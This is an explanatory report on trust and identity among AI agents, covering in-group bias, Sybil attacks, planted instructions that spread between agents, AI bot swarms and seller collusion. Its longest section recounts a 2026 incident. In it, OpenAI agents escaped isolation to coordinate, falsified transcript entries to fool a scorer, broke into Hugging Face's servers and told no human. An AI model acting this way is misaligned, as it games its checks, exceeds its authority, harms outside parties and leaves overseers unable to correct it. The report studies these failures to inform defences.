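Agents may also favour peers who share their opinions. Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025), in *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, used language models to recreate a 1966 experiment in which people discussed a subject with four others and then chose two of them as companions or co-workers. Two of the four agreed with the participant, one of the participant's race and one of another race. Choosing at random would produce this pair one time in six. People chose it 20% to 40% of the time in one setting and about 60% in another. On average, GPT-3.5 chose it 93% of the time, Qwen 2.5 67% and Llama 3 66%.

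Agreeing with a companion does little harm, but Borah and colleagues found the same preference when agents needed accurate information. Each agent, playing a person with political views, saw how often several sources shared those views and how often they were right about an unrelated pattern in sentences. It then had to choose a source to consult. When one source agreed with it politically but was right only half the time, and the other disagreed but was right 80% of the time, the agents mostly chose the first:

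| Model | No remedy | Reminder to be accurate | Told to be an open-minded citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 89% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 83% | 65% | 95% |

The reminder made a large difference only for Qwen 2.5. Describing the agent as an open-minded citizen made two of the models worse, although in another test it was the best remedy for groups of like-minded agents judging whether news was true. Developers should therefore test a remedy on the task their agents will do. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study is mainly about shared beliefs, which may influence a model differently from a label alone.

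A modest bias can distort a reputation system even if nobody lies. Suppose members approve 85% of one another's jobs but only 75% of identical jobs by outsiders. After 100 jobs, a member scores 86/102, or 0.84, and an equally good outsider 76/102, or 0.75. If the warehouse operator accepts only agents above 0.8, it will turn the outsider away. Discounting dishonest reporters doesn't help, because each report looks like an honest opinion.

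Hiding the labels from the model that writes the reports would probably help more, judging by the results when Lee hid them and when Lei and colleagues removed the descriptions. Alder's scheduler still needs to know which agents work for Alder before it shares confidential orders. The scheduler's software can check that with credentials and omit the owner's name from the text the model reads when it rates a delivery.

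## False members: many identities, impersonation and infiltration

The 100 accomplices that praised a bad device in the reputation example could all be Sybil identities of one party. One program can generate 100 key pairs in seconds and sign each report with a different key. Any group that counts votes or reports by name will treat each key as a separate agent.

An agent on a network sees another agent only as an identity, such as a public key, that stays the same from one message to the next. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed that without a central authority to match identities to the parties behind them, one party can appear as many, except under conditions that no large system is likely to meet.

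### The tenth false identity

Suppose twenty honest agents vote to assign the docks, using a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol, which needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* that lie.

If an attacker adds nine false identities, the group has 29 members, and it needs at least 3 × 9 + 1 = 28 to tolerate them. A decision takes 20 votes, which the 20 honest agents can supply on their own.

A tenth false identity brings the group to 30 members, but a group needs 31 to tolerate ten liars. If a decision still requires 20 votes, the ten can vote with half of the honest agents to give dock 4 to Alder and with the other half to give it to Birch. If the group raises the requirement to 21 votes, the ten can block every decision by staying silent. The false identities must therefore number fewer than half the honest agents, and an attacker can break that limit by creating another key on a machine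 it already has.

### Why the members can't check for themselves

Two identities can prove that they belong to different parties only by doing something together that one party could not do alone. The group might send each newcomer a puzzle that takes a certain amount of computing to solve. Or it might send each one a large file of random data to store, and later ask for samples of it. Douceur proves that such tests have several limits.

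An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member can solve ten puzzles in the time allowed for one. In the warehouse, the puzzle must be easy enough for the forklift's controller, and a rented server has far more than ten times the controller's power.

The group must also test everyone at the same time. If it tests newcomers one after another, an attacker can solve a puzzle under one name, then use the same machine to solve another puzzle under a different name. With a storage test, the group can keep checking members after admission by asking for new samples of the stored file. But the test works only if the file fills most of the device's storage, which leaves little room for its real work.

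Members could share the testing by vouching for agents they have checked. Suppose the group accepts any agent that two members vouch for, and each of the twenty members tests newcomers at a time of its own choosing. A single cheap device could pass the test with one pair of members, start again under a new name with the next pair, and have ten identities after going through all twenty members. It could also stop after gaining two identities, since those could vouch for any number of others.

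Preventing all this without an authority would require the parties to have nearly equal resources and every member to test every identity at the same moment. Any identity accepted through vouching would also need more vouchers than there are faulty parties in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic at large scale, even though his proof assumes a network that delivers every message, which favours the defenders. They seem even less realistic for AI agents, which may run on anything from a forklift to a data centre.

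### Making identities costly

A group that can't prevent false identities can still charge for each identity. At £50 each, an attacker would pay £500 for the ten needed to break the group of twenty. This may deter someone who wants a better dock, but not someone who wants a lorry carrying £50,000 of electronics.

Websites often require visitors to solve a visual puzzle, which takes human effort. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues point out in *SybilLimit* that an attacker can post the same puzzles on its own website and have visitors there solve them. Such tests have a more basic problem for a group of software agents, because its legitimate members are not people either.

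Identities that are easy to replace cause trouble even if a party uses only one at a time. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) study agents that cheat, drop their name and return as newcomers. In each round of their model, random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see every name's full record, but players can freely take new names.

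If members punish only names with a record of cheating, a cheat can take a new name and everyone will cooperate with it again. If all members stop cooperating after anyone cheats, no one gains by cheating, but one accidental defection ends cooperation for the whole group. A more robust arrangement is for newcomers to cooperate with established members, who sometimes defect against them. A cheat that changes its name is treated as a newcomer again, so it does better to keep its name and cooperate.

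The dues also fall on newcomers that have never cheated. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where members occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can do much better. If a fraction α of the members leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the best average payoff is about

1 − α / (2 − α)

compared with 1 for full cooperation. If a tenth of the members leave each round, the group loses about 5%, and if a quarter leave, it loses about 14%. This suggests that distrust of newcomers would cost more among agents that their owners start for a single job and then shut down.

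The group could replace the dues with an entry fee and treat newcomers well once they have paid. This works badly when some agents' owners are much richer than others. In the model, an agent gains one unit of payoff by cheating once, so the fee must be worth at least one unit to the cheat. If one unit is worth £1 to a poor owner and £100 to a rich one, the fee must be at least £100 to deter the rich owner's agent. But if members stay for ten rounds on average, the poor owner can expect to gain only about £10 from joining. A fee high enough to deter cheats with rich owners would therefore exclude honest agents with poor owners.

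### Limiting identities through social links

An attacker can generate keys freely, but it can't make honest people trust it. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) bases a defence on this difference. It represents identities as a network in which each link means that two people trust each other in real life. The attacker can add any number of false nodes and link them to one another, but each link between a false node and an honest one, called an attack edge, requires an honest person's trust.

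SybilGuard works roughly like this:

1. Every node sends a long route through the network. Each node along the way uses a fixed table, so a route that arrives by a given link always leaves by the same link.
2. If two routes cross the same link in the same direction, they merge and stay together from then on.
3. An honest node accepts a newcomer if their routes meet and the newcomer has registered its key at the meeting point.
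4. Routes from false nodes can reach the honest part of the network only through attack edges, where they merge. Each attack edge therefore gives the attacker only a limited number of places to register keys.

In a simulated network of a million honest nodes, SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 false nodes per attack edge. SybilLimit, which uses many short routes from each node, accepted about ten. An attacker would need about 500 attack edges to outnumber the honest nodes under SybilGuard, and nearly 100,000 under SybilLimit. Half as many attack edges would be enough to break the Byzantine bound.

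Both schemes assume that the honest part of the network is well connected, so that a route of moderate length could end almost anywhere in it. Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, tested SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar schemes on a network without this property, made of two honest communities of 256 nodes each, joined by only a few links. They ranked the nodes by how far each scheme would trust them, starting from one trusted node. The four rankings agreed best on the first 256 nodes, which were almost exactly the trusted node's own community. The schemes had detected which nodes were close to the trusted node, so honest members of the other community looked like false ones. An attacker could also do better by choosing its few links carefully.

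The assumption that attack edges are scarce did not hold on Renren, then the largest social network in China. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied about 660,000 false accounts that Renren had banned. More than 70% had no link to any other false account. The largest connected group contained 63,541 accounts, which had 134,941 links to one another and 9.8 million to ordinary users. A scheme that looks for tight clusters with few outside links would have missed these accounts.

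Renren had more success detecting false accounts by their behaviour. These accounts sent far more friend requests than ordinary users, and strangers accepted only 26% of them, while ordinary users had 79% of theirs accepted. A detector using signs like these classified about 99% of 2,000 test accounts correctly. In six months, Renren used it to catch about 100,000 of the 660,000 banned accounts. An attacker who knows the signs can send fewer requests to avoid detection, but this slows the attack.

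Yang and colleagues' results don't fully refute SybilLimit, because its designers assumed links that represent much stronger trust than a Renren friendship does. For AI agents, a contract between two agents' owners might count as such a link, but a record that two agents exchanged messages should not, because an attacker's agents can easily start conversations with honest ones.

### Certifying that each party has one identity

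The remaining response is to have an authority do the matching. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls trusted certification the only approach that could eliminate false identities completely, and credits Douceur with proving it. But it adds that Douceur doesn't say how to ensure that each party gets only one certificate. In practice someone has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive in a large system. The authority must also find and revoke lost and stolen identities.

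It is also unclear what should count as one party. A haulier may have good reason to run fifty bots, each of which needs its own credential. The group can still give the haulier one vote by counting owners instead of credentials. But the haulier could then register ten subsidiaries to gain more votes, so the protection would again depend on the price of an identity, in this case the cost of setting up a company.

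Some groups implicitly depend on an authority. Douceur describes a storage system that derived each machine's identity partly from its internet address. The system therefore relied on the organisation that allocates addresses, and a proposed privacy feature that let machines vary their addresses would have weakened the system. An agent platform that allows one account per phone number similarly relies on telephone companies.

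Certification usually reveals who each member is, but Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that gives each person one identifier per community without learning which identifier it is. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and carbon paper inside copies the signature onto a letter. Encryption can do the same with keys. A member that cheats can't return with a new certificate, so other members no longer need to treat certified newcomers worse than established members. The intermediary might still guess who owns an identifier that appears just after a request, so members should wait a random time before using theirs.

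A certificate also can't prevent members from confusing two similar names. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker that registers a server under almost the same name as a genuine tool, so that agents call the wrong one. The certificate for the similar name may be valid. Software that compares the key or the full identifier with a stored copy will catch the difference, but a language model reading a list of names may not.

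### A genuine member that serves an outsider

An attacker can avoid all these checks by impersonating or taking over an agent that has already passed them. It might steal the haulier's key and pose as the haulier's bot, or hide instructions in a delivery note that the bot reads. A language model receives both its owner's orders and the documents for its task as text, so it can mistake instructions in a document for orders from its owner. The bot then works for the attacker without its owner knowing.

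| | Stolen key | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What peers see | A valid signature, perhaps from an unfamiliar machine | A valid signature from the usual machine |
| Does revoking the key help? | Yes, once peers learn of it | Only until the bot gets a new key, unless someone removes the text |
| Does attestation help? | Yes, if the thief's machine can't pass it | No, because the program is unchanged |
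| What limits the harm | Keys locked in hardware, short-lived credentials | Narrow permissions, separate approval for valuable actions |

Locking a key in a security chip stops a thief from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the machine can still have the chip sign messages with it.

Taking over a member also damages the vote more than adding a false one, because the group loses an honest agent. Twenty honest agents can tolerate nine added false identities, but only six compromised members among the twenty. A group needs at least 19 members to tolerate six compromised ones, and at least 22 to tolerate seven. Yu and colleagues count a compromised node as a false one in SybilLimit, since the attacker controls it completely. The node's links to honest nodes then become attack edges, so an attacker who takes over one well-connected member gains many of them.

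An infiltrator does not have to send false messages. Wang and colleagues describe an attack in which a robot poses as a cooperative teammate and watches how the others move. It predicts where they will cause congestion and plans its own route to avoid it. Comparing its reports with other agents' would not expose it, so the group has to limit what each member can observe.

Planted instructions can spread if they tell an agent to include them in its messages. Suppose *k* peers read each affected agent's messages and each obeys with probability *p*. Each affected agent then affects *k* × *p* others on average. With made-up values of *k* = 5 and *p* = 0.3, the average is 1.5. In a large group, the number of newly affected agents then grows by half at each step, from one at the start to about 11 after six steps. If a filter cuts *p* to 0.15, the average falls to 0.75, and the instructions stop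 spreading after affecting about four agents, including the first.

These averages can be misleading when agents share a model. A text that works on 30% of a mixed group may work on every copy of one model and on no other agents. In a group made up entirely of copies of one model, the text might then work on nearly every member or on none.

The group can reduce *p* by limiting what members may send one another. If the gate controller accepts only a dock number, a time and a lorry's registration, a compromised bot can send it a false time but not a paragraph of instructions. Agents that must exchange free text can't use this defence fully, but ordinary software can still check permissions before every valuable action, so that persuading the model is not enough to open a gate.

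### Bot swarms and false consensus

False members can also mislead a community that never holds a vote. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to share it, and an agent that reads reviews might do the same. Suppose each independent favourable review doubles the odds that a haulier is reliable. Ten such reviews would multiply the odds by 1,024, but if one party wrote all ten, the agent should at most double the odds.

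*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) warns that AI agents could produce this kind of false agreement on social media. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared aims while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older bot networks were fairly easy to detect because they mostly repeated the same messages. Members of a swarm could join different communities, argue in each one's style and appear to reach the same view independently.

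Schroeder and colleagues separate documented trends from forecasts. As evidence, they cite Russia's human-run influence campaign on Twitter in 2016. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They expect AI to remove some of the limits of such campaigns, and predict that one operator could run thousands of personas, test many versions of a message and keep the best. They say the resulting harm to democracy would depend on how platforms, governments and the public respond.

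Investigators have found many false accounts, which used AI to varying degrees. The US Justice Department (2024) announced a search of 968 accounts that Russian actors had used in an "AI-enhanced" bot farm. In August 2026, the social network X said it had identified 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, 200 of which had posted content against AI (TechRadar, *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*).

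Before the 2026 US midterm elections, the monitoring company Cyabra examined about 274,000 posts on six races and estimated that one in nine came from inauthentic accounts (UA.News, *2026 U.S. Elections*, 2026). Cyabra said that people ran some of these accounts and that real users still accounted for 99.8% of views on X. Nobody has shown that the accounts changed any votes.

Some false popularity is also crude. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* describes videos from a network that researchers link to Russia. One had 155,300 views but only two likes and no reposts, which suggests the operators had inflated the view count.

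The case closest to the forecast comes from a *New York Times* investigation, relayed in ynet's report on the "bot armies" of Iran and China. US intelligence and security sources said that Iran, China and private Israeli companies had run campaigns in which AI agents opened accounts, wrote posts and answered users almost without human involvement. One of the companies, IntelEye, confirmed it had bought about 10,000 accounts and that agents had operated about 1,000 of them. It said the model chose the subjects and wrote the texts, but denied running an influence campaign and called the work a defensive research experiment. Meta said the activity looked like a coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts.

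These accounts showed that agents can run many personas with little oversight. Some accounts supported the Israeli prime minister and others opposed him, so they did not simulate agreement. IntelEye itself confirmed the basic facts, but the claims about Iran and China are harder to assess because they rest on statements by US officials. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) still describes swarm infiltration of political communities as a plausible scenario.

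False consensus may also be aimed at AI systems. Schroeder and colleagues point to a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The sites seem intended for the programs that collect training data for language models. If a model learns a false claim from these sites, all its copies may repeat it, and an agent that asks several of them for a second opinion could mistake their answers for independent confirmation.

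Platforms can look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, but swarms can vary their timing and wording, and grassroots campaigns also produce bursts of similar posts. Schroeder and colleagues therefore aim to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover, rather than to stop them completely. They propose continuous monitoring with public audits, and optional labels for posts that probably come from a swarm. Mistakes would harm real people, and opponents could also falsely accuse real people of being bots.

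Suspicion of fake accounts also harms people whose accounts are real. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if machine-written posts fill people's feeds, users and ranking algorithms will rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. An honest person with a new account would then find it harder to be heard, much as newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model are treated worse because some of them might be cheats using new names.

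## Agents that found one another: the message board of July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI formed a group, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Unlike every group described so far, this one had neither a founder nor a rule for joining. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote down before acting. An agent "believes" a claim, in the sense used in *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), if it has stated the claim and acted on it,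 whatever it may or may not experience.

### How the agents found one another

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to obtain a piece of data called a flag, and is told that it will fail if it gets the flag any other way. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model, and according to *Deviant Machines* (2026), 93% of the discussion on the agents' message board was about those tasks.

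The agents shared an internal service that did not keep their activity separate, so some noticed signs of others. One agent concluded that its task was impossible and reasoned that other agents might have the same or a related task. Late on 8 July, it left a request for help on the service. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. One newcomer wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

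The founder was partly right in thinking that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. It had prompted most of them itself, but other agents had started a smaller board five hours earlier, which the founder didn't know about, and at least two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. Agents had also used an earlier board, which OpenAI erased when it rebuilt the service after an outage on 4 July.

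*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the agents' convergence on one board doesn't show how they got there. Simon points out that parallel discovery could come from a common disposition, similar instructions, shared training or the same available service. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it isn't surprising that many searched in the same place. It may also take very little to start such a group. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), one configuration line listing a shared board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it.

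A similar case began in May, when OpenAI agents working on separate web-research tasks started editing a dormant programming wiki. They left about 17,000 edits, in which they exchanged answers and ways around their restrictions. They used more than 3,700 names, but Simon notes that nobody can tell how many agents this represents, since one agent could have used several names and several agents could have shared one.

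### Names, duplicates and coordinators

The investigators could trace most messages on the July board to the agents that wrote them, and they found that a name usually referred to one agent throughout. Agents chose their own names, often from the task they were working on. The founder called itself PHASEONE10841. Ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and added a suffix to distinguish itself. OpenAI redacted the suffix, so METR calls this agent PHASEONE[big].

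PHASEONE[big] introduced itself as an "exact duplicate" with a much larger remaining budget, meaning it could run longer. The founder sent it a file of notes and reasoned that it "can take over research".

The agents called another agent an "exact duplicate" if it had the same task. A shared task helped them decide whom to work with, because duplicates could use each other's notes and solutions directly. A shared model didn't help, since almost every agent on the board was a copy of the same one. Some agents with the same task formed teams, whose members often had names with the same number and a different letter, such as 23619B and 23619E.

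Larger projects needed coordinators. Although nobody had given it any authority to delegate, PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Simon calls this an emergent hierarchy but adds that the evidence shows only temporary delegation, with no power to enforce an order.

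The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could claim to be the "owner" of a file, post HOLD to make others wait, or post VETO to forbid a step. In one team, only agent B was supposed to change one particular file. The file disappeared and B didn't answer. Agent D had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D.

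This was a sensible use of a timeout, but the rule was easy to abuse. Another agent gave the board about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, less time than a single tool call can take, then treated the silence as consent. Other agents ignored holds or overwrote one another's work, and some of these disputes turned into open conflict.

### Why the board turned to Hugging Face

Within hours, the agents worked out how to obtain the flags without using the intended flaws. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting their flags.

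An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it couldn't easily tell the others what had happened. The mistaken belief therefore persisted and spread among the board's members, who even warned newcomers not to look at the flags. Many agents worked on ways to deceive the scorer, including tampering with their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of which appeared to be small tests.

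Agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to find information about the scorer. They broke into its servers on 11 July, and by that afternoon most of the board's traffic was about the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly.

METR had AI agents look for the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons, and the average was between three and four:

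| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective, or reciprocity | 21 |

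The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. The agents that joined in the busiest hour may also have differed from those that started the attack.

The companies describe the motive differently. *Deviant Machines* reports that Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for reference solutions. OpenAI found that most already had the correct flag and called the episode "a failed metagame". The table is consistent with both accounts, since most joiners gave both reasons. An AI agent that picked a main motive for each joiner judged that about 60% wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% wanted solutions or other agents' records.

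### Names that anyone could use

Hundreds of agents coordinated the attack without any way to check who had sent a message. Anyone who could post on the board could use any name. An outsider who found the board could probably have sent orders as PHASEONE[big].

The problem became obvious early on 13 July, when an agent admitted that it had mixed up two names, posted as another agent and triggered something by mistake. Another agent worried that an impostor might do this deliberately. A coordinator called CDA23 then posted a public key and began signing its messages. Within two and a half hours, at least 19 agents had posted keys, and by the end of the day they had sent 429 signed messages.

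The signatures had no root of trust, so a valid one showed only that a message came from whoever had first posted that key under that name. If an impostor had posted a key as CDA23 before the real agent did, the impostor's signatures would have been just as valid. One agent could also have posted keys under five names.

The scheme also depended on agents checking the signatures. Some did, and one planned to use its own key only for important approvals. But another agent considered verifying a signature, noted that the message looked as if the right agent had signed it, and apparently acted on it without checking. An unchecked signature gives no more protection than a name, and it can make an agent less careful.

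Even a perfect scheme would not have solved the larger problems. Simon distinguishes how well a group coordinates from whether its beliefs are true and whether anyone has authorised its actions. CDA23 could prove that an order was its own, but the agents were still wrong about the scorer and had no permission to be in Hugging Face's systems.

### Sacrifices, refusals and silence

Some of the board's experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them or make its task impossible. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find volunteers among agents with little budget left. One agent accepted a risky test, announced it and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were posting warnings not to repeat the test.

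Another agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part in such an experiment and then tried to delay. A second agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its own result was already worthless and that the information would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". The investigators could not confirm that it went ahead.

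Gizmodo quotes the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen as being surprised by how altruistic the agents were toward one another. However, many volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it would give up 0.02 expected passes and the others would gain 3, so it should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 1/150 of its own. An agent with a 50% chance of passing would need to value another's pass at more than 1/6 of its own.

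Sacrifices by agents that still had good prospects would therefore be much better evidence of altruism. But in the clearest case of an agent weighing such prospects, it decided against the sacrifice. This agent was the first to propose one type of experiment and prepared to run it on itself, then estimated the risk to its own task and cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting.

A few agents refused to join the attack. One recognised another agent's work as malicious and decided to avoid it. In OpenAI's report, as quoted in *Deviant Machines*, an agent called the break-in "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't". Agents also sometimes restrained one another. One asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private data set to request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed.

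Such objections rarely made much difference. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These agents seem to have treated the others' participation as a reason to take part, although it was no evidence that anyone had authorised the attack.

No agent is known to have told a person what was happening. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to contact anyone and did not look for one. A few reported problems to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority. Models don't always behave like this. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents that came into conflict with their peers sometimes asked for a person to decide, but the conflict gave them more reason to want an outside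 judge.

### How far the record can be trusted

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. These were copies of some of the agents under investigation. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR warns that its report may therefore make the agents seem better coordinated or better intentioned than they were, and it can't rule out that the analysis agents lied.

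OpenAI first supplied about 285 selected transcripts, which it later estimated to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90% of the board's activity from 7 to 13 July. Some findings still rest on small samples from the earlier set. For example, the search for agents that recognised the attack as out of scope used only 10 to 30 transcripts, so nobody knows how common refusals were.

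OpenAI also set the dates and could redact the report, though the investigators say they noted any important omissions. They could not question the main research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Their remit did not include how its behaviour arose in training, which is the information most relevant to why the agents helped one another.

### Why the agents helped one another

*When Models Identify as a Swarm*, an online essay written before METR's report, proposes that a shared identity spread through the board. It starts from evidence in *The Artificial Self* that cues in a conversation can change what a model takes itself to be. The proposed process has four steps:

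1. An agent reads messages that treat it as part of a "swarm" or "collective".
2. It adopts this description of itself.
3. It writes similar messages, so later arrivals see more of them.
4. As a member of a swarm, it follows other agents' assignments, imitates them and puts the group's interests first.

The agents did use both words, but the timing doesn't fit the hypothesis very well. The founder called the others "a collective" soon after they began to reply, when the board had little culture to pass on. Agents that discovered the board during the attack also joined in very quickly. This doesn't disprove the hypothesis, because a newcomer could read hundreds of messages at once. It would be better to test whether collective language became more common over time, and whether the agents that used it helped more. The essay proposes both comparisons, but METR's report contains neither.

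A reader of the essay suggested a simpler explanation, that agents helped others in the hope of getting help in return. The essay's author replied that both explanations could be true and quoted an agent that had reasoned this way. But METR found very few explicit trades, and some agents helped when they could no longer benefit. The founder passed on its notes as its budget ran down, and other agents arranged for information to reach the board after they had submitted their answers and stopped running.

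Shared interest fits more of the evidence. Agents with impossible tasks all believed they had to fool the same scorer, and one general method would have helped all of them. This explains why 97 of the 100 joiners wanted information about it. But shared interest doesn't fully explain their effort, because an agent that cared only about its own score would have done best to let others do the work and then copy the result. The investigators looked for such free-riding and didn't notice any.

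The agents may have had a habit of helping. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. In a later reproduction, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents contacted others much more often when their instructions said they had received such training. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* calls this crude evidence, since a sentence in a prompt is a poor substitute for training. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that had separate goals and no shared reward. Across four models, these agents bypassed a required review to do another agent a favour in 58.8% of runs on one benchmark and 95% on another. They interacted repeatedly, so some may have expected favours in return.

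The July incident can't settle the matter because most of the meanings of "my group" coincided. The agents had the same principal, nearly all were copies of one model, and many had the same task or the same obstacle. There was no member list to separate insiders from outsiders. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, argue that the public evidence can't show whether agents valued one another's success for its own sake. They propose experiments in which different motives would lead to different choices. The first two tests below follow their approach, and the third would test the swarm hypothesis:

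| Change to the experiment | If the agent identifies with the group | If it expects favours in return | If it shares the others' goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy can gain only if the agent loses | Keeps helping | Helps only if the copy can repay it | Stops helping |
| Nobody will learn who helped | Keeps helping | Stops helping | Keeps helping |
| Messages never mention a "swarm" or "collective" | Helps less | No change | No change |

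Each test assumes that the change affects only one motive. For example, if secrecy also made an agent suspect it was being tested, the agent might stop helping for that reason. Perrault and Wilder therefore recommend combining several experiments that rest on different assumptions.

They tried their approach on current models in a simulation where each agent earns credits for its work and pays 10 credits a round to keep running. An agent whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently. In one example, an agent with 9 credits chooses jobs for itself and for another model that has 20. The models cooperated for different reasons, and changing how the prompt described the task or the agent's role could dramatically alter their behaviour. A result for one model in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to the agents on the July board.

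## When cooperation within a group becomes collusion

The agents on the July message board worked for one company and believed they faced the same obstacle, so they had reasons to help one another. Competing sellers have a reason not to cooperate, because each can profit by taking the others' customers. They also can't rely on a contract, since courts don't enforce agreements to fix prices. They can still collude if they expect to meet again and to retaliate against anyone who cheats.

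### The threat that keeps prices high

Suppose *n* hauliers each have a bot that quotes a price every morning for the warehouse's deliveries. Their costs are the same, the lowest quote wins all the work, and tied bidders split it equally. If every bot quotes the price a monopolist would choose, the hauliers make a total profit of *M* a day, or *M*/*n* each. One bot can undercut the others by a penny and take almost all of *M* that day, but the others then quote at cost from the next morning onwards, and nobody makes a profit after that.

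Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the bot values later profits. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what £1 earned tomorrow is worth today. Profit the day after tomorrow counts for δ², and so on. Keeping to the high price is therefore worth

*M*/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = *M* / (*n*(1 − δ))

Undercutting brings *M* today and nothing afterwards. No bot gains by it if

*M* / (*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ *M*, that is, if δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

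The table applies this to a total profit of £120 a day. The last column is for rivals that take two days to notice a cheat, so δ² must be at least 1 − 1/*n*.

| Sellers | Each seller's daily share | Lowest δ, cheating noticed next day | Lowest δ, noticed after two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £60 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | £40 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 8 | £15 | 0.875 | 0.94 |

The threat is believable because once the others quote at cost, no bot can earn anything by changing its own quote. Collusion is harder with more sellers because each has a smaller share to lose.

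δ can also stand for the chance that the bots will meet again the next day. The average number of days they deal with one another is then 1/(1 − δ), so the condition says that they must expect at least as many days as there are sellers. An owner who starts a bot for a single job gives it no future profits to lose. For bots that quote every day for years, impatience hardly matters. At 5% interest a year, δ is about 0.99987, which would be enough for more than 7,000 sellers.

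Those sellers would still have to settle on a price. Because *M* cancels out of the condition, the same δ supports any price between cost and the monopoly price. Quoting at cost every day is also stable. The theory explains when collusion can last but doesn't predict whether it will start. Sellers that can talk to one another can start it much more easily.

### Three to eight sellers

In Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, competing sellers fixed minimum prices over a private channel. These sellers played in groups of three to eight, and all paid the same wholesale price.

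Anthropic's agents needed only three rounds to agree. Earlier pricing programs had to learn by trial and error that high prices were profitable. Anthropic's agents were already trying to avoid a price war in the first round, before one had cost them anything, so the idea probably came from their training.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board and matched them to the penny, which Anthropic also calls collusion.

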